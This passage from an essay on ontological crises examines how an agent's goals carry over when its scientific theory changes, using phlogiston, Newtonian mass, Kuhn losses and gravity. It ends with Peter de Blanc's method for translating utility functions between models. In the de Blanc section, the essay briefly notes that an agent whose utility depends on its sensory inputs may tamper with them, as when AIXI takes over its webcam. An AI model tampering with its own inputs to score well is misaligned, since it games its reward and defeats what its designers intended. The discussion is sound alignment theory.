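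Psillos objected that this separates Priestley's intentions from his beliefs. Priestley thought the gas in his vessel was air without phlogiston, and he meant to talk about the one thing that was both. On Psillos's view, he could refer to oxygen by saying "this air", but virtually never by saying "dephlogisticated air". This seems too strict, given how chemists communicated. *Reference, natural kinds and elements* reports that late eighteenth-century researchers on opposite sides of the dispute treated "dephlogisticated air" as almost exactly equivalent to other names for oxygen, although the word "dephlogisticated" had no counterpart in the new chemistry. Ladyman (2011) is more generous than Psillos, arguing in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that some central terms of phlogiston theory can count as referring.

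Applied to the chemist's two goals (an application that none of these philosophers makes), the accounts come out roughly as follows:

| Account of reference | Produce dephlogisticated air | Remove phlogiston from the room |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, with no description | Make oxygen | Remove whatever made Stahl's fires burn |
| Strict description | Lapses | Lapses |
| Lewis, with near misses | Make oxygen, if it fits nearly enough | Lapses |
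| Kitcher | Make oxygen or lapses, depending on the use | Lapses |
| Psillos | Lapses | Lapses |

On the purely causal account, "phlogiston" refers to whatever made Stahl's fires burn. Oxygen is a good candidate, so to achieve her second goal, removing the phlogiston from the room, the chemist would have to remove the oxygen. She wanted the phlogiston out so that candles would burn brightly and people could breathe, but removing the oxygen would put out the candles and kill the people. A term can therefore keep its reference through a change of theory even when pursuing the goal would defeat its purpose.

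The strict description theory has the odd result that the chemist's goals lapse on either reading of "dephlogisticated air". If the term means air that somebody has freed of phlogiston, none exists, and she fails whatever she does. If it means air that contains no phlogiston, all air qualifies, and she succeeds whatever she does. Her second goal is also met whatever she does, since every room is already free of phlogiston.

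Kitcher's account seems the most faithful to what Priestley was doing, but an agent would find it hard to apply. Priestley made each remark on a particular occasion, which helps us interpret it. A goal written into an agent once and consulted every day may have no such occasion. If the agent acquired the goal by watching Priestley fill his vessels, it should probably make oxygen. If the agent worked out from Stahl's theory that air would be better without phlogiston, the goal refers to nothing. If the agent did both and stored the result under one name, asking what "we would have meant" may not produce an answer.

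The agent also has to decide which account of reference to use. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* argues that this choice may itself depend on the science, because we may need incompatible theories of reference to understand different chemical theories' claims about the world. An agent that hoped to avoid a choice about its goals by asking what its words referred to might then have to choose a theory of reference instead.

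### Newton's "mass"

Newton's theory is almost exactly right about slow bodies, whereas phlogiston theory was badly wrong, so one might expect Newton's terms to keep their reference more easily. Norton explains why with a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each. If the coins in the bag weigh 51 grams in total, there are ten of them, because the number of coins must be whole. The small error doesn't matter because the possible answers are far apart. Likewise, he argues, a theory can be slightly wrong about a quantity and still refer to it if no other suitable quantity is nearby. Newton's theory and Einstein's give the moon practically the same mass, so Norton takes both to refer to the same property of the moon.

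Norton adds that people who think theories partly construct the objects of science will see many possible referents close together, and so will expect a small change of theory to change what a term refers to. But even a firm realist has two candidates for what Newton's term "mass" referred to, because relativity supplies both rest mass and relativistic mass. A body's relativistic mass is its rest mass multiplied by γ, the factor that also appears in the relativistic formula for kinetic energy. For a body as slow as the moon, γ is so close to 1 that Newton could not have measured the difference between the two masses.

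Newton held both that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass does not change with its speed. In relativity no quantity satisfies both claims. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed, while rest mass stays constant but gives too little momentum. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton meant, and that his word "mass" *partially denoted* each without fully denoting either.

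Many of Newton's statements are still simply true, because they are true on both readings. If he had put a body on a balance and reported a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, he would have been right whichever quantity he meant. He was also right that a body with more mass takes more force to accelerate from one given speed to another. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true on only one reading, so Field would call it neither simply true nor simply false. He would say the same of "mass does not change with speed", which is true only on the other reading. The conjunction of these two claims is false on both readings, so it is simply false.

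Rest mass and relativistic mass each satisfy most of what Newton said about mass. If neither fits better than the other, Lewis's 1970 rule seems to imply that Newton's word "mass" named nothing. Field's account is better here, because it would be strange to say that nobody before Einstein had ever correctly stated the mass of anything.

Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an older example. Before Newton, people used "heavier" without distinguishing mass from weight, which are almost exactly proportional at the surface of the earth. Suppose one lump of gold on the moon has a mass of 3 kilograms and another on the earth has a mass of 1 kilogram. The moon's gravity is about a sixth of the earth's, so the lump on the moon has more mass but only about half the weight. In the old usage, there is no fact about which lump is heavier. If both lumps were on the earth,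 the larger one would be heavier whether the word meant mass or weight.

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that Newton's "mass" had always referred to rest mass. They granted that partial reference is conceivable but denied that this was a case of it. They also denied that modern physicists use "mass" for two different things. Physicists' usage has since shifted in their favour. Okun wrote in *The Concept of Mass* (1989) that the modern language of relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian one, which does not vary with velocity. Brown noted in *On the concept of mass in relativity* (2007) that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* quotes a letter in which Einstein said it is not proper to speak of a moving body's mass as growing with its speed. Newton himself defined mass at the start of his *Principia*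 as the quantity of matter in a body, which does not increase when the body speeds up.

Relativistic mass equals a body's total energy divided by c², so the quantity remains even if physicists stop using the name. But Earman and Fine may well be right that Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass. If they are, and the agent wanted whatever Newton's word referred to, then a goal about mass carries over intact as a goal about rest mass.

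In 1979 David Papineau pointed out a different weakness in Field's account. Field thought that many current scientific terms are probably indeterminate too, and he accepted that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss. If "rest mass" is one of these terms, Papineau argued, we have no reason to expect any of Newton's statements to come out simply true, because a statement that is true on both current readings may be false on a future one. This means we can't guarantee the truth of Newton's statements, but it hardly puts all of them in doubt, since any successor to relativity will have to match its predictions about a body on a balance.

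### An agent that wants little mass

Field did not apply his idea to choices, but the following example does. Suppose an agent learned Newton's physics and wants to have as little mass as possible. After it learns relativity, it must take one of three bodies, A, B or C. A and C are at rest in its laboratory, and B moves at 0.6c, where γ is 1.25.

| Body | Speed | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|---|
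| A | 0 | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |
| B | 0.6c | 1.0 kg | 1.25 kg |
| C | 0 | 1.3 kg | 1.3 kg |

B is better than A if "mass" means rest mass, but worse if it means relativistic mass. B is better than C on either reading. The ranking of B against a body at rest depends on the reading whenever that body has a mass between 1.0 and 1.25 kilograms.

Let R be the set of readings that the old term allows, and let M_r(a) be the mass of a on reading r. The agent can keep as much of its old ranking as the readings have in common by adopting this rule:

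a is better than b if and only if M_r(a) < M_r(b) for every r in R.

With this rule, we can say exactly how a goal lapses in part. The agent's goal carries over with a choice, because the old goal does not single out either reading. If the agent does not choose a reading, it keeps its ranking wherever all the readings agree and has none elsewhere. It knows that it should not take C, since A and B are both better on every reading, but it has no ranking of A and B.

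Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. Suppose the laboratory also contains D, a body at rest with a mass of 1.15 kilograms. The agent has no ranking of B and D either, although A is better than D. If it treated missing rankings as ties, it might swap A for B and then B for D, and end up with more mass on both readings. To avoid this, it could refuse any body that is worse on every reading than one it has already given up. It could also pick one reading and stick to it.

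A goal can still rank every option when the reference of one of its terms is indeterminate. Field discusses a case, due to Robert Brandom, of a community that develops the mathematics of complex numbers on its own and uses different symbols for the two square roots of −1. The roots have the same mathematical properties, so there is no fact about which of the community's symbols corresponds to our *i*. But swapping the roots throughout never changes the truth of a mathematical statement. An engineer whose goal contained one of the symbols would therefore rank every design the same way on either reading, and the goal would carry over intact.

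Some philosophers deny that reference is ever indeterminate. On the view that Field associates with Timothy Williamson, there is always a fact about what a vague term applies to, even if nobody can find it out. An agent that accepted this could treat the two readings as rival hypotheses. If it gave rest mass a probability of p, the expected mass of B in kilograms would be

1.0p + 1.25(1 − p) = 1.25 − 0.25p,

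and the agent should take A if p is below 0.6 and B if it is above. This fills every gap in the ranking. But Field thinks it beyond belief that a fact about whether people before Newton meant mass or weight could be hidden from us in the way that the inside of a black hole is. If he is right, p does not measure the agent's ignorance of anything. It is a weight that the agent has chosen to give to each reading, like the half credit that the household robot gave to a half-melted coin.

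Relativistic mass also depends on who is measuring it. An observer who moves through the laboratory at 0.1c in the direction opposite to B finds that C has a relativistic mass of about 1.31 kilograms and B about 1.33, so B is no longer better than C on every reading. If R includes a reading for every moving observer, B is certain to be better than a body at rest in the laboratory only if that body has a mass of at least 2 kilograms. The agent can avoid this by counting only measurements made in its own laboratory. But its old goal did not include that restriction, because in Newton's physics all observers agree about mass.

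### Caring about the thing or about the description

Even from a complete theory of reference, an agent would learn only what its terms had referred to. To work out what it should do, it would also need the premise that it wanted the thing its term referred to, whatever that thing turned out to be like. This premise is sometimes false. Norton observes that Jews, Christians and Muslims all refer to the same city as Jerusalem, though they describe it in terms of different events and some of the beliefs behind their descriptions contradict one another. To extend Norton's example, suppose a pilgrim on the way to Jerusalem stops believing in the event that drew him there. Jerusalem is still the city he was referring to, but he may well no longer want to go.

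A thirsty traveller on Putnam's other planet is in the opposite position. She has always wanted water, and on Putnam's account there is none on the planet. But if she wanted water because it quenches thirst, she should drink XYZ, whereas a chemist who had travelled there to collect H₂O should not collect it. The causal theory gives both of them the same account of the word "water", so it can't explain why they should act differently.

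The same question can change a ranking even where every candidate referent gives the same one. B is better than C whether "mass" refers to rest mass or to relativistic mass. But suppose the agent wanted little mass because it believed that bodies with little mass are easy to push. In relativity, how strongly a moving body resists a push depends on the direction of the push. Petkov notes that in 1905 Einstein defined two masses for this reason, a longitudinal one for pushes along the line of motion and a transverse one for pushes across it. The longitudinal mass is γ³ times the rest mass, which for B is about 1.95 kilograms. B is therefore harder than C to speed up along its line of motion, so an agent that cared about how easy bodies are to push should take C.

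People can often say which they cared about, at least when asked the right question. One could ask the gunner whether he would still want his cannonballs to have impetus if it turned out not to push them. Such a question is harder for an agent whose goal is only a utility function U. In the medieval model impetus always pushes, so U never had to score a state in which it does not. Likewise, no state of Newton's model contains a body that resists a push more in one direction than in another. The agent could search its whole old ranking without finding out whether it had wanted little mass or an easy push, because in every situation it had been able to imagine, the bodies with little mass were the ones that were easy to push.

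## Problems that a new theory stops solving

Most of the agents so far wanted to have or do something, such as collect coins or visit planets. An agent can also want an explanation, and a change of theory can leave such a goal unmet even if every word in it keeps its reference. "Metal" applied to gold, iron and copper before and after Lavoisier. But phlogiston chemists had an explanation for why metals are so much alike, which chemists then lacked for more than a century after him.

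Philosophers call it a *Kuhn loss* when a new theory does not solve a problem or explain a phenomenon that the older theory did. Kuhn described such losses in the ninth chapter of his 1962 book without naming them. The name seems to come from Heinz Post, whom Saunders (1993) credits with it in *To What Physics Corresponds*, although Post's 1971 paper denied that successful theories suffer such losses. Post's correspondence principle requires a new theory to recover the well-tested part of the old one.

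People use the name for at least four things:

- An explanation disappears, although everyone still accepts the fact that it explained.
- Scientists declare a problem illegitimate and stop working on it.
- A problem moves to another field.
- The standard for a solution changes, so that an answer which used to count no longer does, or the reverse.

A single episode can involve several of these. Hartmann's *On correspondence* (2002) quotes the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who also counted the narrowing of a field and its members' growing difficulty in talking to outsiders. Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* uses "Kuhn loss" even more broadly, for the discarding of standard beliefs. That is probably too broad to be useful here, since a scientist can discard a belief without losing the solution to any problem.

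### Why metals are alike

Before Lavoisier, chemists thought their theories should explain the qualities of substances. His reform eventually eliminated the "principles" they had used for this, including phlogiston, and chemistry lost its explanation of why metals are alike. According to Kuhn, chemists made up for the loss by changing their standards, so that for much of the nineteenth century, failing to explain the qualities of compounds didn't count against a chemical theory.

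After quantum mechanics, chemists took such questions seriously again. They now explain the colours of substances and why some are solids and others gases, and they attribute the shine and conductivity of metals to outer electrons that can move from atom to atom. Any phlogiston chemist in 1770 could have explained why metals are alike, whereas chemists in 1850 had no explanation and those in 1950 had a much better one.

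Kuhn mentions another loss from the same revolution. Phlogiston chemists had cited the inflammable gas made from carbon as strong support for their view. Even after Lavoisier's theory prevailed, it could not explain how this gas formed.

Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, adds several things that Lavoisier's theory got wrong or left unexplained. On that theory, the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which gives up its caloric as it condenses into a solid or a liquid. Burning should therefore require oxygen gas. But gunpowder burns without air, using oxygen already in the solid powder. Burning carbon also gives off plenty of heat, although the product is a gas.

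A gap in the new theory is a Kuhn loss only if the old theory had filled it. The English chemist Henry Cavendish thought the phlogiston theory explained all the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did. In 1784 he wrote that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water, so experiments could hardly decide between the two theories. Chang thinks nobody can say clearly which theory fitted the facts better without an agreed way of combining each theory's successes and failures into one measure. He also argues that chemists adopted Lavoisier's theory less quickly and less unanimously than most historians have supposed.

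Others have denied that chemists lost anything of scientific value. Veli Verronen objected in 1992 that Kuhn's best example came from an immature science, so it could not show that mature sciences lose solutions. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, defends phlogiston theory as the first properly scientific theory in chemistry but agrees that its fall does not support Kuhn. In his view, Lavoisier's chemists gave up an older, pre-scientific idea of phlogiston as a principle but kept the scientific achievement, which was the discovery that burning and smelting reverse each other.

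This makes the loss depend on what counts as a scientific achievement, which Kuhn thought a revolution changes. It also does little to help the person who wondered about metals, because chemists had stopped giving the old answer, scientific or not, and had nothing to put in its place.

### Gravity and the direction of the planets

Seventeenth-century scientists had worked hard to get rid of explanations that appealed to the natures of things. They were no longer satisfied with the explanation that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. The new standard was to explain everything by the size, shape, position and motion of small particles that affect each other only by touching. Kuhn reports that many scientists preferred to say that opium particles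 are round and so soothe the nerves they move around.

Newton's gravity did not meet this standard. An innate attraction between every pair of particles of matter looked very much like the stone's old tendency to fall. Newton and many of his successors worked hard to find a mechanism for it. Physicists could not make the theory fit the standard, but they needed it, and by the middle of the eighteenth century almost all of them had accepted that gravity was simply a property of matter.

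Kuhn saw this return to a medieval standard as a change that the new paradigm required, not as a fall or rise in standards. The change was also productive. By the 1740s, researchers could speak of the attractive "virtue" of the electric fluid without being ridiculed, and the study of electrical action at a distance led to Benjamin Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

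In Kuhn's view, physicists lost a solution they already had, as well as a question they were allowed to ask. René Descartes had held that space is full of fine matter, which circles the sun in a great vortex and carries the planets along with it. A smaller vortex around the earth pushes heavy bodies down. This account explained why the planets all go round the sun in the same direction. Newton's laws allow a planet to go either way. If a separate coin toss had set the direction of each of the six planets then known, the chance of all six agreeing would have been 1 in 32. Newton did not believe that mechanical causes alone could have produced this arrangement, and he attributed it to God.

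The vortex explanation had problems, however. The comet of 1682, now called Halley's, orbits the sun in the opposite direction to the planets, against the current that was supposed to carry everything along. A better explanation came after Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 suggested that the sun and planets formed from a single cloud. Astronomers still say much the same, that the planets inherited their direction of orbit from the cloud's rotation.

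The problem had moved from mechanics to the history of the solar system. The laws of motion allow planets to orbit in either direction, and the state of the cloud they formed from determined which one they took. This explains why the planets orbit in the same direction, but it doesn't meet the goal of deriving that direction from the laws alone. A goal that specifies which science must supply the explanation can therefore fail where a less specific one succeeds.

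### Two results that physicists lost and regained

These cases are old, and the lost explanations may not have been much good, so the physics of the 1910s and 1920s provides a better test. The old quantum theory, which came between classical physics and modern quantum mechanics, kept the classical orbits of electrons but allowed only some of them. It had great success with spectra, the particular colours of light that atoms emit. *Kuhn Losses Regained* (Midwinter and Janssen, 2012) describes two results that the theory lost.

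The first example concerns how strongly a gas responds to an electric field. A molecule such as hydrogen chloride has a positive end and a negative end. The field tends to line the molecules up, while heat jumbles them. The formula for the response contains a constant, C. In classical physics, C is 1/3 for almost any model of the molecule, essentially because the molecules can point anywhere in three-dimensional space. In the old quantum theory, C depended on the model and on how physicists applied the quantum rules. Wolfgang Pauli got a much larger value in 1921, and by 1926 Linus Pauling's calculation had made C almost fourteen times its 1912 value. Physicists used C to work out how far apart a molecule's charges are, so their estimate for hydrogen chloride shrank to about a third of its earlier value.

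This did not trouble Pauli. He suggested an experimental test based on the fact that the charges could not be farther apart than the two nuclei. In 1924 the experimentalist C. T. Zahn reported that this upper limit was 6 times the classical value and 13 times Pauli's, so it ruled out neither. Then quantum mechanics arrived, and C went back to 1/3. The physicist John Van Vleck was one of four researchers who showed this independently, in papers published almost simultaneously. He said in his Nobel lecture that the new mechanics had "happily restored" the factor.

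The other result concerns dispersion, which is how a material bends light of different frequencies by different amounts. Materials usually bend higher frequencies more, but in certain ranges they bend them less. Classical theories placed these ranges around the frequencies that the material absorbs, which matched experiments. Theories based on Niels Bohr's model of the atom placed them around the frequencies at which the electrons orbit, which are generally quite different from the absorption frequencies. Bohr and others recognised this as a serious objection, and Hendrik Kramers resolved it in 1924.

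Physicists had evidence for the dispersion result all along, but reliable measurements in favour of C = 1/3 seem to have come only after 1926. The old quantum theory's values began to look absurd only then. Van Vleck called them "wonderful nonsense" in a 1963 interview with Thomas Kuhn, his former doctoral student. As far as Midwinter and Janssen know, Kuhn never used the case as an example of Kuhn loss.

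An agent that wanted to know how far apart the charges in hydrogen chloride are could have kept the same goal throughout. Its best estimate would have fallen sharply and then recovered, but a more accurate estimate would always have served that goal better.

### Whether successful theories suffer losses

Post claimed, as a matter of historical fact, that new theories had always explained the whole of the well-confirmed part of their predecessors. Let S\* be the set of well-confirmed results of the old theory and L\* the corresponding set for the new one, with both in the vocabulary of the old. In a slightly simplified version of Hartmann's notation, Post's thesis is that

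S\* ⊆ L\*,

so that S\* contains nothing that L\* lacks. One of his favourite examples was the periodic table, which chemists kept when quantum mechanics replaced the physics beneath it.

In three centuries of physics and chemistry he found one exception, quantum mechanics, which he thought did not fully recover classical mechanics. He kept the thesis and blamed the exception on the incompleteness of quantum mechanics. He said that theories that violated his principle belonged in the wastepaper basket. The thesis is therefore partly a rule about which theories scientists ought to accept, and they were right not to follow it when they accepted quantum mechanics.

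Hartmann notes that Post also allowed the successful part of an old theory to look smaller from the standpoint of the new one. This concedes a lot, because if supporters of the new theory decide what belongs in S\*, they can leave out whatever they cannot explain. A chemist of 1850 could have said that phlogiston's account of the metals was never well confirmed, and that chemists had kept the only well-confirmed part, which was that metals are alike. Post himself held that low-level patterns last while the higher levels of theory change. The metals fit that description, but someone who wanted to know why metals are alike had lost the explanation.

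In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981), Larry Laudan quotes Post's claim and rejects it, arguing that losses occur at almost every level, from confirmed predictions to theoretical mechanisms. Newton's physics, for example, did not keep most of the laws of Cartesian astronomy. Copernicus dropped the equant, a device that let Ptolemy's planets speed up and slow down. Relativity dropped the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Statistical mechanics had yet to recover the strict irreversibility of thermodynamics, and modern field theory had yet to recover the classical principle that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror.

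Some of the cases on Laudan's list are weaker than others. Experiments in the 1950s showed that some radioactive decays violate the mirror principle, so physicists were better off without their derivation of it. Saunders complains that Laudan gives too little detail, and he answers several of the cases. Physicists had tried to explain light as a mechanical disturbance of the ether, but no version of this worked satisfactorily, so they had no successful explanation to lose. Copernicus, looking back on his life's work, is supposed to have valued the removal of the equant more than the new position of the sun. Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles he used to describe the planets' paths, survive in mathematics because adding up circular motions is an early form of Fourier analysis.

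Saunders concedes that an old theory always contains some explanation with no exact counterpart in the new one. He asks whether the loss is significant, and he defends Post's view only for theories of motion and fields that were systematic, highly mathematical and well confirmed by measurement. This restriction excludes Descartes's vortices and phlogiston.

Dispersion is a difficult case even for this narrower claim. The classical theory was mathematical, and experiments supported the result that the old quantum theory lost. Saunders could reply that the old quantum theory was too inconsistent to count as a proper successor, and that the loss lasted less than ten years. But physicists who refused to work with any theory that lost a confirmed result would have rejected the one that led to quantum mechanics.

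The best-known losses were mostly temporary. That is encouraging, but it may be misleading, because it is much easier to notice that a theory has lost something true if a later theory restores it. Physicists, for example, recognised the trouble with C only after quantum mechanics had fixed it. Losses that no later theory has reversed would tend to go unrecorded, or people would remember them as mistakes that science had outgrown.

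### Adopting a theory that explains less

A scientist who accepts that changing theories brings real losses needs a reason to change anyway. Patton argues that, for Kuhn, evidence alone cannot provide that reason. Scientists test a paradigm, including its methods and norms, only by comparing it with a rival. Those who favour the new paradigm have to persuade their colleagues to look at things differently.

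Patton's example is the layman who scoffed at curved space. Telling him that space is curved would be useless, but one could ask him to set aside what he means by "space" and consider whether matter might affect its shape. One could then show him that this leads to a simpler account of gravity and solves problems for which Newton's theory has no good method. This kind of persuasion consists of giving reasons, and she notes that Kuhn thought scientists could rationally evaluate paradigms in terms of one another. Persuasion is also easier because the two sides usually share far more practices than they dispute.

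She adds that general relativity does not account for more facts than Newton's theory, but "accounts for different facts differently". That seems too strong, because general relativity recovers Newton's successful predictions and also accounts for the irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Her description fits the chemical revolution better, because each side could explain things that the other could not.

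Kuhn thought the choice between theories has to rest more on future promise than on past achievement. Suppose, for illustration, that an old theory solves ten problems and will probably solve one more in the next decade, while a new theory solves eight and will probably solve four more. The new theory is behind today but should be ahead in ten years, by 12 to 11. An agent that wants to explain as much as possible in the long run can reasonably accept the loss. Kuhn said that such a decision can only be made on faith, because nobody knows in advance how many more problems each theory will solve.

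Counting also assumes that all problems matter equally. If the problems the new theory stops solving include two that the agent cares about ten times as much as the others, the old theory still serves the agent better after a decade. This dependence on weights is part of what philosophers call *methodological incommensurability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories are incommensurable in this sense when comparing them requires weighing values such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and no fixed rule determines the weights.

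Copernicus's theory was at first hardly more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it destroyed the accepted explanation of how things move on earth without replacing it. Two astronomers in 1550 who both said they wanted the best theory could reasonably have disagreed about whether to adopt it. One who cared most about simplicity might have accepted it, while one who wanted astronomy to fit with the rest of physics might have waited.

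### Looking for the mechanism of gravity

Suppose that an agent starts work in 1680 with the goal of finding the mechanism that makes heavy bodies fall and keeps the planets in their orbits. It lives for centuries and updates its physics whenever most physicists do. (Kuhn tells the history, but the agent is not his.)

In 1680 the agent accepts Descartes's vortices and believes that it has succeeded. Some years later it accepts Newton's laws and realises that the vortices cannot be right. It has lost its explanation, so its score falls, but its goal is unaffected. It still prefers knowing the mechanism to not knowing it, and a promising attempt to a hopeless one. If anything, it now has a reason to start looking for the mechanism again.

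By 1750 the agent believes that attraction is innate. Its goal of finding the mechanism of attraction presupposes that there is one, but no state of its new model contains one. According to that model, the agent will not find a mechanism whatever it does, so the goal ranks no outcome above another and has lapsed in the same way as the wish for a flask of pure phlogiston.

Some goals do end like this. In the nineteenth century, many able physicists tried to design a mechanical ether that could carry light waves. James Clerk Maxwell was convinced that such a medium existed, although his own theory of light gave no account of it. Physicists abandoned the attempt in the early twentieth century, and relativity then made it hard to see what would have counted as success. Similarly, Kuhn remarks that once people had understood the new ideas of earth and motion, Descartes and Christiaan Huygens could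 see that the earth's motion was "a question with no content for science". This left nothing to discover for anyone who wanted to know whether the earth was really moving, and not just moving relative to something else.

The agent's position in 1750 was different, because nobody had shown that gravity has no mechanism. Physicists had looked for one without success and had then discovered that they could manage without it. That is some evidence against a mechanism, but not much. Suppose the discovery would be worth 1,000 to the agent, a century of searching would cost 1, and the search would have a 5% chance of success if there was anything to find. If p is the probability that a mechanism exists, searching is worthwhile as long as

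p × 0.05 × 1,000 > 1,

which means that p has to be greater than 0.02. An agent that considered the evidence of 1750 might well have put p higher than that. But the agent did not consider it. It adopted a model with no states in which gravity has a mechanism, which had the effect of setting p to zero.

In 1915 Albert Einstein completed general relativity, in which matter curves space and time, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. Kuhn held that the theory explained gravitational attraction and returned physics to standards more like those of Newton's predecessors than those of his successors. So the question of what causes gravity, which physicists had dismissed for more than 150 years, turned out to be meaningful.

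General relativity gives the agent's goal something to rank again, but only if the agent stored the goal in 1750 rather than deleting it because it no longer made any difference. The agent's 1750 model would have shown no difference between storing and deleting the goal, since the goal had no effect on what the agent did in either case.

### The same words with a different standard

An agent that has kept the goal "find out what makes bodies attract each other" since 1680 may still be unable to tell whether Einstein achieved it, because the standard for an answer has changed even though the wording has not. The table shows how well three answers meet three standards. The standards simplify the history, and the last one does not come from Kuhn.

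| Answer | Particles must push each other | An exact law is enough | The influence must pass through the space between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes's vortices | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Newton's innate attraction | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Einstein's curved space and time | Fails | Passes | Passes |

By the agent's original standard, Einstein failed as badly as Newton, because neither theory has particles that push anything. By the standard of 1750, Newton had already succeeded in 1687, and Einstein only improved on his theory. The standard in the last column is the only one by which Einstein achieved something that Newton had not. On a fourth reading, the goal still rests on a false presupposition, because general relativity does not treat gravity as an attractive force.

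An agent can handle this by letting its standard for a good explanation follow that of working scientists. Most people do something similar, and it is usually sensible, because scientists often learn what a good explanation looks like by finding one. But this agent would have declared success in about 1750, although nobody had learned anything new about what makes bodies attract. Physicists had only stopped asking for more than Newton had given them.

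The agent could instead keep its original standard. It would then never mistakenly count its goal as achieved, but it might still be looking for particles in 1950, long after it had good reason to think that gravity does not work by contact. Kuhn denied that there is an external standard for judging these changes, because he saw them as neither improvements nor declines. If he is right, the agent has to choose a standard as well as a translation to carry its goal over. Checking only whether the goal's words still refer to something would not reveal this problem, because "bodies" refers to the same things in every column.

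It would help to know why the agent wanted the explanation. If it hoped to predict the motions of the planets, it could have stopped with Newton's law and turned to Einstein's theory when it needed more accuracy. If it was curious about how the sun can affect the earth across empty space, it should have kept looking until general relativity in 1915. It might also have had a practical purpose. In Descartes's physics, a body is heavy because the matter around it pushes it down, so an engineer could hope to build a roof that kept that matter out and made everything under it weightless. No such roof is possible under general relativity, and an agent that wanted one would gain very little from learning how gravity works.

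## Translating a utility function from the old model to the new

An agent still has to act even if it cannot work out what purpose an old goal served, so a mechanical procedure for translating utility functions would be useful. Peter de Blanc proposed one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He first considered avoiding the problem by defining utility in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but found this unsatisfactory because such an agent may tamper with its inputs. For example, AIXI could take over its webcam.

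He called his method ad hoc. It works for only one class of models and needs too much computation for large models, but it is simple enough to check by hand against the obstacles that Kuhn and Feyerabend described.

### Making each model simulate the other

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent outputs one of a fixed set of *motor symbols*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives one of a fixed set of *sensor symbols*. For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. The probability of each sensor symbol depends only on the new state, so a single matrix, A, lists these probabilities for every state.

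Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, which is the direction of the function f that the household robot needed. Unlike f, φ can hedge. It gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, so it is a matrix whose columns each sum to one. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ and then U:

(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i).

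If φ matches a new state equally to two old states, one worth 0 and the other worth 10, the new state is worth 5.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what anyone calls their states. He also wanted it to match states almost one to one whenever the models are almost the same. To achieve this he added a second map from old states to new. He wrote it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse, and it is called ψ here. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model with φ, applying the old model's Tˣ, and translating the result back with ψ. This gives four requirements:

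- ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action x.
- φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ for every action x.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁.
- A₁ψ should be close to A₀.

De Blanc measured closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, q, approximates another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)).

It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of their columns, always treating the model's own matrix as p and the translated one as q. The best maps are those that minimise the total

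Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The paper's formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would require multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The version above follows the paper's description in words.

In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which is not symmetric. If q is a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time and p is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.144 (with natural logarithms), but if the coins are swapped it is 0.131. This asymmetry probably matters little, because the total compares the models in both directions and stays the same if O₀ and O₁ are swapped. Another reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems.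 But a specific algorithm makes it easier to see where those problems arise.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

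His program started from random maps and improved them by small steps, a procedure called hill climbing. It got stuck at several different local optima. The best result of ten runs was this:

| New cell | Matching old cell | New utility | Chance of returning to the same cell after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.715 |
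| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The goal has moved to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also remarked that translating a state into the other model and back comes close to leaving it unchanged, which is true of the two ends but not of the middle. A round trip from cell 3 is less likely to end in cell 3 (probability 0.276) than in cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355).

Better maps could not have eliminated this loss. The five chances of returning are the diagonal entries of ψφ, and they have the same sum as the four diagonal entries of φψ. None of those four can exceed one, so the five chances add up to at most four. In de Blanc's result they add up to about 3.7.

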